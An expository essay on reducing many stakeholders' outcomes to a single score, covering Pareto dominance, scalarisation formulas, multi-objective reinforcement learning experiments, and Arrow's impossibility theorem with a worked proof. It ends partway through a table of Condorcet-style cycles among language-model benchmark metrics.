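# Reducing many stakeholders' interests to a single measure: aggregation choices and impossibility results

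## What it means to reduce many interests to one number

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach a decision and how an outside evaluator can rank options that affect a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who wrote about voting in eighteenth-century France, and credits Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black with its rise in the twentieth century. Welfare economics, the study of how well off people are under different policies, uses many of the same tools.

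An option such as a tax, a treaty or a dam affects many parties, and its results form a list of numbers, one for each party. Much of this work concerns reducing that list to a single number. Decision-makers want one number per option because they can then compare options easily and choose the one with the highest number. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, adds up gains and losses in money across a population. People who doubt that the reduction can succeed give several reasons, and these differ enough that a proof of one can be no evidence for another, so distinguishing them requires some definitions.

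### Outcome vectors and dominance

A stakeholder is any party whose interests count in the decision, such as a person, a country or a generation. An *outcome vector* is a list of numbers, one for each stakeholder, that describes what an option brings about. In some problems the numbers stand for objectives instead, such as cost and safety, but the mathematics is the same. A *scalar measure* is a rule that gives each option a single real number, with higher numbers for better options. A *scalarisation* is the formula that turns the vector into that number, such as a weighted sum.

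Take two stakeholders and four options, where a higher number means that the stakeholder fares better.

| Option | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

B gives both stakeholders more than D does, so on these numbers neither has any reason to prefer D. Economists say that B *Pareto dominates* D. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. The *Pareto set* contains the options that no other available option dominates, which here are A, B and C.

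Dominance requires no view about whose gains matter more, or even about whether one stakeholder's 10 is comparable to the other's. But it ranks only one of the six pairs among the four options, placing B above D. It leaves A, B and C unranked because any move among them helps one stakeholder and hurts the other. It also leaves A and D unranked. D is outside the Pareto set because B dominates it, but that doesn't make A better than D, and someone who cares mainly about the worse-off stakeholder will put D well above A.

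A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, it places one above the other or ranks them equally. It is *partial* if it leaves some pairs unranked. Both kinds must be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) give the example of a parent who ranks one option at least as high as another only when every child does. The parent's ranking is transitive, but it leaves a pair unranked whenever two children rank that pair in opposite orders.

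Each column of the table already reduces one stakeholder's interests to a complete and transitive ranking, which real people do not always have. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers 36 questions, each a choice between two of nine holiday packages. Only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses contained no violation of transitivity. That figure probably overstates how confused people are about choices they care about, because the questionnaire was long and tiring and its wording caused some of the violations (two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the details in a different order).

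### What the entries mean

If the numbers in the table are *ordinal*, the first stakeholder's 10, 4, 3 and 0 give only a ranking, A over B over D over C, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. If they are *cardinal*, the sizes of the gaps also matter, so going from B to A (a gain of 6) is worth one and a half times as much to the first stakeholder as going from C to B (a gain of 4). Only the zero point and the unit are then arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

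The choice of reading can change the result. If we add up the entries as they stand, A and C tie for first with 10, ahead of B with 8 and D with 6. If we first replace every 4 in the table with a 9 and every 3 with an 8, neither stakeholder's order changes, so on the ordinal reading the new table contains the same information. But B now totals 18 and D 16, which puts A and C last, while B dominates D in both tables.

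Cardinal numbers alone do not make the sum meaningful, because each stakeholder's unit is still arbitrary. Adding across people also requires *interpersonal comparability*, the assumption that an evaluator can compare one person's welfare levels, or gains and losses, with another's.

### Four claims

Critics of single-number measures make at least four claims, which writers often run together:

1. Many scalar measures are possible, and people disagree over which is right.
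2. A complete ranking exists, but no scalar measure represents it.
3. No complete ranking is justified.
4. No general rule for combining preferences meets a set of reasonable conditions.

Each theorem in the later sections is labelled with the number of the claim it supports, because the claims call for different responses. If only claim 1 is true, people need to argue about the formula or vote on it. Claim 2 is a limitation of the real numbers, and an evaluator can get around it by keeping more than one number. If claim 3 is true, any formula overstates what the evaluator has grounds to believe. If claim 4 is true, people need to re-examine the conditions to see which one they could give up.

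The table is enough to show claim 1. The sum puts A and C above B, while a measure that uses only the lower entry gives B a 4, D a 3, and A and C a 0. Both measures rank every pair and respect dominance, and choosing between them is an ethical question. Claim 1 is about measures that order the options differently, but some measures differ only in their scores. As Osborne and Rubinstein show, if a function represents a ranking, so does any increasing function of it. Tripling every score and subtracting 7, for example, leaves the options in the same order.

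### A complete ranking without a scalar

A scalar measure *represents* a ranking if it orders all options exactly as the ranking does. With finitely many options, every complete ranking has such a measure. Osborne and Rubinstein construct one by giving the worst option a score of 1, the worst of the remaining options a score of 2, and so on until every option has a score. Tied options get the same score.

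An evaluator might rank options by the first stakeholder's interests and use the second's only to break ties. This is a *lexicographic* ranking, named after the way a dictionary orders words, letter by letter. It puts the four options in the order A, B, D, C, and the recipe scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Osborne and Rubinstein's example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a patron who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The score 50r − c + 1, where r is the row and c the column, ranks all 2,000 seats correctly because moving back one row adds 50 points, while changing columns changes the score by at most 49.

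Infinitely many options need not cause trouble either, if they are countable, meaning they can be listed as a first, a second, and so on. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, builds the measure by going down the list and giving each new option a number that reflects its rank among the options already numbered. This is always possible because there is another number between any two.

If each stakeholder's outcome can be any real number from 0 to 1, the lexicographic rule still ranks every pair, putting (0.3, 0.1) above (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9) above (0.2, 0.8). But the weighted sum from the cinema example no longer reproduces the ranking. A weight of 50 on the first coordinate gives (0.51, 0) a score of 25.5 and (0.50, 1) a score of 26, although the rule ranks (0.51, 0) higher. A larger weight makes the same error on pairs whose first coordinates are closer together. The economist Gérard Debreu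 showed in 1954 that no formula can score every pair with a real number and preserve this ranking.

His argument runs by contradiction. Suppose that some function u represents the ranking. For every first coordinate a from 0 to 1, the pair (a, 1) ranks above (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0), and the two values are the endpoints of an interval on the number line. If b is smaller than a, then (a, 0) ranks above (b, 1), so the whole interval for a lies above the whole interval for b. This means that no two intervals overlap. Since there is a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers) between any two real numbers, we can pick one from each interval and so match each a with a different rational. But the rationals are countable, and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that the real numbers from 0 to 1 are not, so u cannot exist. In Dean's shorter version of the proof, the second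 coordinate takes only two values, so one continuous stakeholder and one yes-or-no stakeholder are enough to produce the failure.

Debreu also found the general condition, which *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) restates. An uncountable set of options has a scalar measure if and only if it contains a countable subset that is *order dense*, meaning that whenever two options outside the subset differ in rank, some member of the subset falls strictly between them. The lexicographic ranking does not meet this condition, because only pairs that begin with a can fall between (a, 0) and (a, 1), and a countable subset contains no such pairs for most values of a.

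Claim 2 has little practical effect because decision-makers choose from finite lists, and any ranking of a finite list can be represented by giving each option a single number. The theorem matters more to someone who wants a formula for all possible outcomes and believes that one interest has absolute priority over another. That person can rank every pair of outcomes but cannot represent the ranking with one real number per outcome, although two numbers compared in order are enough.

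### Where the ranking itself is in doubt

Claim 3 is more serious for anyone who wants a score. Of any two real numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so every scalar measure produces a complete ranking, even of options that nobody has grounds to rank against each other.

Without ties, the four options have 24 possible complete rankings, and 12 of them put B above D, as dominance requires. Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order can be extended to a complete one. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) cites this theorem and infers that at least one utility function can represent any incomplete preference. That does not hold in general, because a complete ranking may have no scalar, as the lexicographic ranking shows. Even where a scalar exists, it ranks every pair that the partial ranking leaves unranked, so it does not represent that ranking in the exact sense above. The same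 paper describes an alternative that leaves those pairs unranked. It uses a family of functions and counts x as at least as good as y only when every function in the family gives x at least as high a value. For A to D, two functions are enough to reproduce dominance exactly, one for each column of the table.

Dominance's failure to rank two states does not by itself establish claim 3. Piggins and Salles (2007) discuss a case, based on an argument of Sen's, in which one of two people is better off in state X and the other in state Y. Dominance cannot rank the states, but if X is much better for the one and only slightly worse for the other, a planner could reasonably put X first by comparing one person's gain with the other's loss. Dominance never makes such comparisons, so a defender of claim 3 has to show that these further reasons also fail to settle the ranking.

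Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, argue on more practical grounds that completeness is often too much to demand. They point to global environmental policy and pandemic response, where people disagree about how averse to inequality a society should be. Their criteria respect dominance and favour transfers from the better off to the worse off, but may leave other pairs unranked. This is a sensible way to act on what people agree about. As an argument for claim 3 it is incomplete, because disagreement over the right ranking is what claim 1 describes, and one of the parties might be correct. Philosophers who hold that some options are incomparable, neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good, make the stronger case.

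Claim 4 concerns rules, and a rule has to work for whatever preferences the stakeholders turn out to have. Majority voting can fail to do this. If one voter ranks x over y over z, another y over z over x, and a third z over x over y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is circular. Arrow's impossibility theorem is far more general. It shows that with two or more people and three or more options, no rule based on individual rankings alone meets all five of Arrow's conditions. An evaluator can still rank A to D completely, and with a score, in the case at hand.

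### Stakeholders on the scale of a civilisation

The definitions so far assume a fixed set of stakeholders, each with a known number. That assumption is harder to meet for decisions that affect a whole civilisation. Some of the stakeholders are states, and one number for a state already combines the interests of millions of citizens, so much of the reduction happens before the vector is formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theory in which each individual has several welfare functions, for different dimensions of welfare or different opinions about it. One could treat a state the same way, but the evaluator would then have to compare dimensions or opinions as well as stakeholders.

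Other stakeholders, such as people born two centuries from now, cannot vote or answer questions, so whoever makes the decision has to estimate how they will fare. This weakens the case for working with rankings alone. Rankings suit a vote, but Sen argued that a planner judging which option is better for everyone may need welfare information that can be compared between people.

The choice can also determine who the stakeholders are. Policies on population or extinction risk lead to futures with different people in them, so the outcome vectors can differ in length. For example, B is (4, 4), while the future (4, 4, 2) includes a third person. Dominance can't compare the two, because it requires an option to be at least as good for every stakeholder, and B has no entry for the third person. Entering a zero would be a judgement about the value of never existing, which the definition of dominance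 does not supply. If the future has no end, the vectors may also be infinitely long, and even a plain sum may not be finite.

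## Formulas that turn a vector of outcomes into a score

The most common scalarisation is the *weighted sum*, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ is the outcome for stakeholder i and wᵢ is the weight on it. With equal weights it is the utilitarian formula, and the score depends only on the total, so a gain of 1 adds the same amount whether it goes to the best-off stakeholder or the worst-off. Unequal weights favour particular stakeholders, but they don't change with how well those stakeholders are doing, so a weighted sum does not penalise inequality as such.

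At the other extreme, the *minimum* of x₁, …, xₙ depends only on the worst-off stakeholder's outcome, so no gain to anyone else can make up for a loss to that stakeholder. It also gives (3, 3) and (3, 9) the same score, even though the second dominates the first. *Leximin* avoids this by comparing the worst-off stakeholders first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. But among pairs in which the first stakeholder is the worse off, leximin is the lexicographic ranking. If outcomes can be any real numbers, Debreu's proof therefore applies, and no single number can represent leximin (claim 2).

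The *Nash product*, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, lies between the two. The same percentage change in any stakeholder's outcome has the same effect on the score, so doubling one outcome offsets halving another. For example, (8, 2) and (4, 4) both score 16.

| Option | Outcomes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
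| D | (3, 3) | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Like the minimum, the product and leximin put B first. Even leximin ties A and C, because each contains a 0 and a 10. The ranking by product depends on where the scale starts. If we add 10 to every entry, A becomes (20, 10) with a product of 200 and B becomes (14, 14) with a product of 196, so A now ranks above B. The same change doesn't alter the rankings by sum or by minimum.

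### One family with a dial for inequality

The equal-weight sum, the product and the minimum are all cases of the *power mean*, ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use it for every p up to 1. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it turns into the nth root of the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. (Above 1 the formula would reward inequality.)

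A lower p gives more priority to the worse off. If one stakeholder has 8 and another has 2, a small gain to the poorer one counts 4^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to the richer one. The two gains count equally at p = 1, while the poorer stakeholder's gain counts twice as much at p = ½, four times as much at p = 0 and sixteen times as much at p = −1.

Kim and colleagues define the power mean only for strictly positive outcomes, and A and C each contain a zero. The formula still works for p between 0 and 1. For p at or below 0, we can replace the zero with a small positive number and let it approach zero, in which case the score also approaches zero. With zeros handled this way, A and C score higher than B when p is above about 0.76 and lower when p is below that. At p = ½ they score 2.5 each, which is below even D's 3.

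According to Kim and colleagues, the power means are the only welfare-based scores that meet several standard conditions. These include monotonicity (making a stakeholder better off must not lower the score), anonymity (swapping who gets which welfare level must not change the score), and independence of scale (multiplying everyone's outcomes by the same factor must not change the ranking). The theorem narrows the disagreement in claim 1, but someone who accepts all of these conditions still has to choose p, which is an ethical judgement about inequality.

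### Why efficient choices can look like weighted sums

Each option is a point on a plane, with the first stakeholder's outcome on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. To maximise the sum, we move the line as far up and to the right as we can while it still touches an available point.

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. If the available outcomes form a convex set, every point in the Pareto set maximises some weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and not all zero. To prove this, let u be any point in the Pareto set. No available point is better than u for everyone, because such a point would dominate u. The points that are better for everyone, available or not, also form a convex set, and a straight line can always separate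 two convex sets that do not overlap. This line passes through u, because u is available and lies on the edge of the set of better points. The line's coefficients are the weights. None of them can be negative, because the better points extend without limit in each stakeholder's direction and a negative weight would put some of them on the wrong side of the line. With more than two stakeholders, the line becomes a *supporting hyperplane*.

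The best technical point in favour of scalar measures is that a planner may refuse to state any exchange rate between stakeholders, yet some weights would have led to the same choice if the set of available outcomes is convex and the choice is undominated. Suppose the planner can have A, C, (6, 6) or any point on the segments between them, and picks (6, 6). That point scores 6 under any weights that sum to 1, while A scores ten times the first weight and C ten times the second. The choice is therefore consistent with any weight on the first stakeholder from 0.4 to 0.6.

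The implied weights should also agree from one decision to the next, at least where the outcomes of the decisions add up. For example, a planner might face two decisions affecting stakeholders A and B, and choose an intermediate option in each. In the first decision, giving B one more unit takes one from A, so the choice implies equal weights. In the second, giving B one more unit takes three from A, so the choice implies that B's units count three times as much. The planner could make both stakeholders one unit better off by taking one unit from B in the second decision, which gives A three, and then moving two units from A to B in the first.

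The theorem proves only that these weights exist, not that the planner had them in mind or that they are fair. Where defensible weights might come from is a separate problem. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that the converse of the theorem is false. If each stakeholder can have anything from 0 to 1, giving the second stakeholder a weight of zero makes (1, 0) one of the maximisers, although (1, 1) dominates it.

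Requiring every weight to be positive excludes dominated points, but also some undominated ones. If the Pareto set is a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), positive weights never select (1, 0), because any positive weight on the second stakeholder, however small, moves the best point up the curve. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that every point in the Pareto set is a limit of points that positive weights select. With three or more stakeholders, though, such a limit may be dominated. Che and colleagues give an exact condition for convex sets that are closed (include their own boundary). A point is in the Pareto set if and only if it can be selected by maximising a series of weighted sums, each over the points that maximised the previous one, with every weight positive in the last sum.

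### Points that no weighted sum selects

The four options in the table are isolated points, so they don't form a convex set. The midpoint of A and C is (5, 5), which no option provides. B scores 4 under any weights that sum to 1. One of the two weights must be at least ½, so A or C scores at least 5. Therefore no weighted sum selects B, even though no other option dominates it.

In general, a weighted sum misses the parts of a Pareto set that bend inward, away from the better outcomes. *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) states that this cannot happen when the possible decisions form a convex set and every objective is concave, which rules out increasing returns. Otherwise, someone who varies the weights to see what is possible may miss some of the options. The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* adds that evenly spaced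 weights don't produce evenly spaced points.

How much it matters that no weights select B depends on what the sum is for. A utilitarian who thinks the sum measures how good an outcome is will not mind, because B provides 8 units of welfare and the alternatives provide 10. It is a problem for someone who uses weights to search for options, because they would never find B. It also disproves the claim that every efficient choice behaves as if weights had been set, because B is efficient. Other formulas do select B, so the result bears only on claim 1.

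One reply is to toss a coin between A and C, which gives each stakeholder an expected outcome of 5. Allowing all such lotteries makes the set of expected outcomes convex, and Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum also uses lotteries. For other formulas, the order of the steps matters. Kim and colleagues distinguish between averaging the outcomes and then scoring them, and scoring each outcome and then averaging the scores. If the formula is the minimum, the coin toss scores 5 by the first method, which beats B's 4, but 0 by the second, because some stakeholder gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

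### Chebyshev scalarisation

A formula can select B without lotteries only if its curves of equal score bend. For example, a power mean selects B when p is low enough. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005) describes results that link the curvature of a scoring function to the Pareto points it can select.

*Chebyshev scalarisation* measures each option against a utopia point z, which combines the best value for each stakeholder and is usually unattainable. Here z is (10, 10). *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) gives the score as the largest of the weighted gaps wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ|, and the option with the lowest score is best. (Adding a minus sign makes higher scores better.) With weights of ½ each, the largest weighted gap is 5 for A and C, 3.5 for D and 3 for B, so B is best. B remains best for any weight on the first stakeholder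 between 0.375 and 0.625.

Points with equal Chebyshev scores form a right-angled corner, which fits into a dent that a straight line would pass over. A particular point in the Pareto set can be selected by giving each stakeholder a weight inversely proportional to their gap at that point. All the weighted gaps are then equal, so another option could score better only if it had a smaller gap for every stakeholder, and it would then dominate the point. Setting z slightly beyond the best values keeps every gap above zero, so this method also works for A and C.

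*Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) cites the general theorem that Chebyshev scalarisation can find every weakly Pareto-optimal point, even when the set of outcomes is not convex. A point is weakly Pareto-optimal if no option improves on it for all stakeholders at once. A unique winner is always in the Pareto set, but a tied winner may not be. For example, with equal weights, (4, 4) ties with (4, 7) because the largest gap in both is 6, even though (4, 4) is worse for the second stakeholder and no better for the first.

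If z is set to the best available values in each evaluation, the ranking also depends on which options are included. Adding a fifth option, (20, 0), moves z to (20, 10). A's largest gap is then 10 and B's is 16, so with equal weights A now beats B, although neither has changed. Fixing z in advance avoids this, but someone has to choose its value.

### A comparison in two small environments

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding its actions. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the reward is a vector. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how many undominated solutions an agent finds when it chooses actions by weighted sums or Chebyshev scores. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1, which gave 11 settings for two objectives and 64 for three, trained an agent on each setting, and averaged the results over 10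 trials.

In the first environment, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure that is more valuable the farther away it is, and it loses a point for each step. The Pareto set contains ten solutions and bends inward. The weighted sums found the two at the ends, and the Chebyshev scores found three. Pareto Q-learning, which compares reward vectors without using weights to turn them into a score, found nine.

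The poor Chebyshev result does not contradict the theorem, which is about exact optimisation over complete outcomes. In this experiment the agent applied the formula to its estimates for each separate action, and Shah and Jeewa note that this method is not guaranteed to reach the Pareto set. Under both formulas, agents also lost solutions they had found earlier in training. The 11 weight settings may also have been too few.

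Hypervolume, one of the study's measures, captures little of the difference. It is the size of the region that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. The weighted sums missed eight of the ten solutions but still reached 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97%.

The order reversed in the second environment, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes. The weighted sums had a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for Chebyshev, and found 12 solutions against 9 (14 and 11 in the paper's text). Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states, and the true Pareto set is unknown, so we can't tell how much each formula missed. Two small environments are weak evidence about which formula is better in general, but they show that a method may fail to find a point in practice even if it can reach it in theory.

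### Portfolios of policies

Kim and colleagues argue that even a complete Pareto set may not help a decision-maker much, because it is typically large and comes with no guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs. They propose a *portfolio* instead, a small set of policies chosen so that, for every p up to 1, at least one of them achieves a fraction α of the best possible score. The decision-maker can then compare a few concrete policies without first choosing p.

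Their algorithm starts with the best policy for a very low p and raises p until it can no longer guarantee that this policy is good enough. It then adds the best policy for the new p and continues until p reaches 1. It doesn't have to check every value of p, because the power mean of a fixed set of outcomes never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at the bottom of an interval of p values is at least α times the best score at the top, the policy is good enough everywhere in between.

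The number of policies needed depends on α and on the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, but not on the number of stakeholders. For a ratio of 100 and an α of 0.9, the bound in the proof allows roughly 90 policies. The experiments never used more than ten:

| Problem | Size of portfolio | Share of the best score, at the worst p |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster | 1 / 2 / 4 | 70.6% / 90.4% / 99.8% |
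| Calls from health workers in an Indian maternal health programme | 1 / 2 / 7 | 92.4% / 98.2% / 100.0% |
| Simulated taxi serving 4 routes | 1 / 3 / 10 | 66% / 97% / 99% |

Five policies picked at random for the disaster problem reached only 62.7%. The guarantee takes a lot of computation, since building the five-policy portfolio for that problem required solving 62 optimisation problems. A method that solved only five reached 92.1%. All these percentages are relative to the best policy in a finite set that the researchers had trained beforehand, so they would be lower if measured against a better policy outside that set.

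For the four options in the table, B by itself is a portfolio with an α of 0.8, because its worst case is at p = 1, where it scores 4 and A scores 5. A and B together reach the best score at every p. C is left out because the power means satisfy anonymity and so give it the same score as A, although the second stakeholder gets 10 from one option and nothing from the other. Kim and colleagues chart how each policy affects different age and education groups, but a chart of the portfolio would not include C.

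## What can be inferred from rankings, and what comparisons between people add

The formulas above need a number for each stakeholder, but an evaluator often has only a ranking from each. Majority votes between pairs of options can then form a cycle, which happens when three people rank the options K, L and M as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | K | L | M |
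| Person 2 | L | M | K |
| Person 3 | M | K | L |

K beats L, L beats M and M beats K, each by two votes to one. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They matter when a committee votes in stages. If it puts K against L and then the winner against M, M wins. If it starts with L against M, K wins, and if it starts with K against M, L wins. A chair who knows the members' preferences can therefore get any result by choosing the order of the votes.

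For a long time, people who studied voting took one method at a time and looked for its faults. In 1951, Arrow instead listed conditions that a good method should meet and asked which methods meet them.

### Arrow's conditions

A rule, in Arrow's sense, takes one ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and returns a ranking for the group. (This is one of the meanings of "social welfare function".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their standard form, which in plain words are:

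- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings. Three options have 13 possible rankings, including ties, so for three people there are 2,197 combinations.
- *Social ordering*: the answer is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
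- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer.

Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. By Arrow's theorem, every other rule also fails at least one condition when there are three or more options.

### A proof by shrinking groups

A group of people is *decisive* for x over y if the rule places x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, however the others rank the two. Weak Pareto makes the group containing everyone decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this group step by step until it contains one person, who is then a dictator.

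The first step is to show that a group that can decide one pair can decide every pair. Suppose the rule places x above y whenever everyone in a group G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take a third option z. Let everyone in G have the order x, y, z, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. The rule places x above y by assumption, and y above z because everyone prefers y to z, so by transitivity it places x above z. The people outside G may rank x and z either way, and by independence the position of y doesn't affect how the rule ranks that pair, so G is decisive for x over z. Now let everyone in G have the order z, x, y, and let everyone else put both z and y above x. By the same reasoning, G is decisive for z over y. Repeating these two arguments shows that G is decisive for every pair.

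The second step shows that a decisive group with two or more members always contains a smaller decisive group. We split the group into two parts and assign the rankings from Condorcet's example. Everyone in the first part ranks the options K, L, M; everyone in the second part ranks them M, K, L; and everyone outside the group ranks them L, M, K. The whole decisive group prefers K to L, so the rule places K above L.

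If the rule places K above M, it does so although only the first part prefers K to M. By independence, it must then place K above M whenever people divide over the two in this way, so by the first step the first part is decisive for every pair. If the rule does not place K above M, then M ranks at least as high as K. Since K is above L, M is also above L. Only the second part prefers M to L, so by the same reasoning the second part is decisive for every pair.

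We can keep splitting until one person is left, because the number of people is finite. That person is a dictator, which contradicts the fifth condition.

There is a reason the second step uses Condorcet's rankings. Livson and Prookopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule that always ranks every pair and meets Arrow's other conditions produces a cycle for some combination of rankings. They also show that some such cycle runs through all the options, however many there are. The group may then not even have a first choice, which is worse than a cycle among three options in a long list.

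### What the theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem establishes claim 4, which is about general rules, so a particular group may still have a defensible ranking. If all three people rank K above L above M, that ranking is undisputed. Even in Condorcet's example, an evaluator has a good reason to put K first after learning that person 1 will go hungry unless the group picks K, while the other two would hardly notice the difference.

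The economist Ian Little made a related objection in 1952. If people's tastes changed, he wrote, we would expect a new social ranking, but it need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Independence requires a resemblance because it connects the ranking for people's actual preferences with the rankings for preferences they might have had. Someone who wants to rank options only for a particular group with its actual preferences can reject independence.

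In 1976, Robert Parks and, separately, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published impossibility theorems that apply to a single set of preferences too. These theorems replace independence with a much stronger condition, *neutrality*, which requires the group to treat two pairs of options alike whenever people divide over them in the same way. Suppose a policy would take a little from Peter, who is rich, and give it to Paul, who is poor. Peter is against it and Paul is for it. Now suppose that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and the policy again takes from Peter and gives to Paul. Peter is still against it and Paul is still for it, so neutrality requires the same verdict on both policies. Few people would accept that, and anyone who doesn't can set these theorems aside.

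### Giving up a condition

Unrestricted domain is the easiest condition to give up when we know something about people's preferences in advance. Suppose a town has to choose a low, medium or high budget for a flood barrier. Each resident has a favourite budget and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The preferences over K, L and M are not single-peaked along any line, because the middle option would have to be nobody's last choice, and each of the three is someone's.

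Single-peaked preferences are plausible when people disagree about how much of one thing to have, but much less so when they disagree about who gets what. Suppose three people must divide 100 units, each caring only about their own share, and the options are (60, 40, 0), (0, 60, 40) and (40, 0, 60). Two of the three prefer the second to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. Arrow accepted that a rule need not handle preferences that never arise. Assuming that everyone is selfish excludes many preferences, but it still allows majority cycles like this one, and a decision that affects many countries or generations will usually be partly about shares.

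The second possibility is to drop independence. Under the Borda count, each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the group ranks options by their total points. For the four options in the report's main example, the first stakeholder's ranking is A, B, D, C and the second's is C, B, D, A. B gets 4 points, A and C get 3 each, and D gets 2, so B wins. But if the first stakeholder moved D from third place to last, C would rise to 4 points and tie with B, although neither stakeholder has changed how they rank B against C. If D were removed, A, B and C would tie with 2 points each. It is odd that D can affect the result this much when both stakeholders rank B above it.

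The Borda count also rewards dishonesty, an objection to which Borda reportedly replied that his method was for honest people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by a point. If the first voter falsely ranks B last, A wins.

The word "irrelevant" in "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is loaded. As Gerry Mackie pointed out, independence required the ranking of Gore and Bush in the 2000 American election to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. Marc Fleurbaey gives a better reason to relax it. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to know how each would rank this allocation against the one with their baskets swapped. Under independence, we can't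 use this information unless the swap is one of the two options being compared, so a rule that satisfies independence cannot take envy into account. I think this shows that independence is too strong for a planner who cares about fairness, though the case for it is better in elections, where people vote strategically.

The third option is to accept a group ranking that is less than fully transitive. A rule could keep transitivity for "better than" and give it up for "equally good", and Sen showed in 1969 that some rules of this kind meet Arrow's other conditions. But Allan Gibbard proved that all of them are oligarchies, meaning that there is a group of people such that the rule places x above y whenever all of them prefer x, and never when any of them prefers y. The rule ignores almost everyone if the oligarchy is small, and gives each person a veto if it includes everyone. In the main example,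 the rule that gives everyone a veto places B above D and declares every other pair equal, so A is equal to both B and D even though B is better than D. It would be more natural to call A unranked against both, and then the rule is just Pareto dominance.

Accepting cycles is harder, because a cycle is useless to a planner who has to choose from all the options in it. Whichever option the planner picks, another counts as better for the group. A cycle does make sense as a record of contests, and Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where nobody expects rock to beat paper just because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper.

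### When the voters are criteria

The voters in the proof need not be people. They can be criteria, each of which gives a ranking of the options. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that this is why one person's preferences sometimes form a cycle. Someone who always prefers the option that is better on more criteria can have cyclic preferences, just as a majority of voters can in Condorcet's problem.

Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of science. Scientists choose between theories by their fit with the data, their simplicity and their scope, and these criteria can conflict. The best-known reply, which draws on a point Susan Hurley made about moral criteria in the 1980s, is that people's preferences could have been different, but a criterion such as simplicity can rank two given theories in only one way. A rule for choosing theories therefore doesn't need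 to cover every combination of rankings. Michael Morreau has also argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to theory choice, although he has shown that the theorems for a single set of rankings sometimes might. Those theorems depend on neutrality, which a scientist can reject by saying that a large gain in accuracy is worth a small loss of simplicity.

Hurley's reply works best when the options are fixed. People who run a benchmark, a standard test for comparing machine-learning models, apply the same method to new models and new tasks all the time, so they do need a rule that handles many combinations. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked at how such rules behave on HELM MMLU, which tests language models on 57 subjects and records several metrics for each. On formal logic they found this cycle among three older models:

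| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

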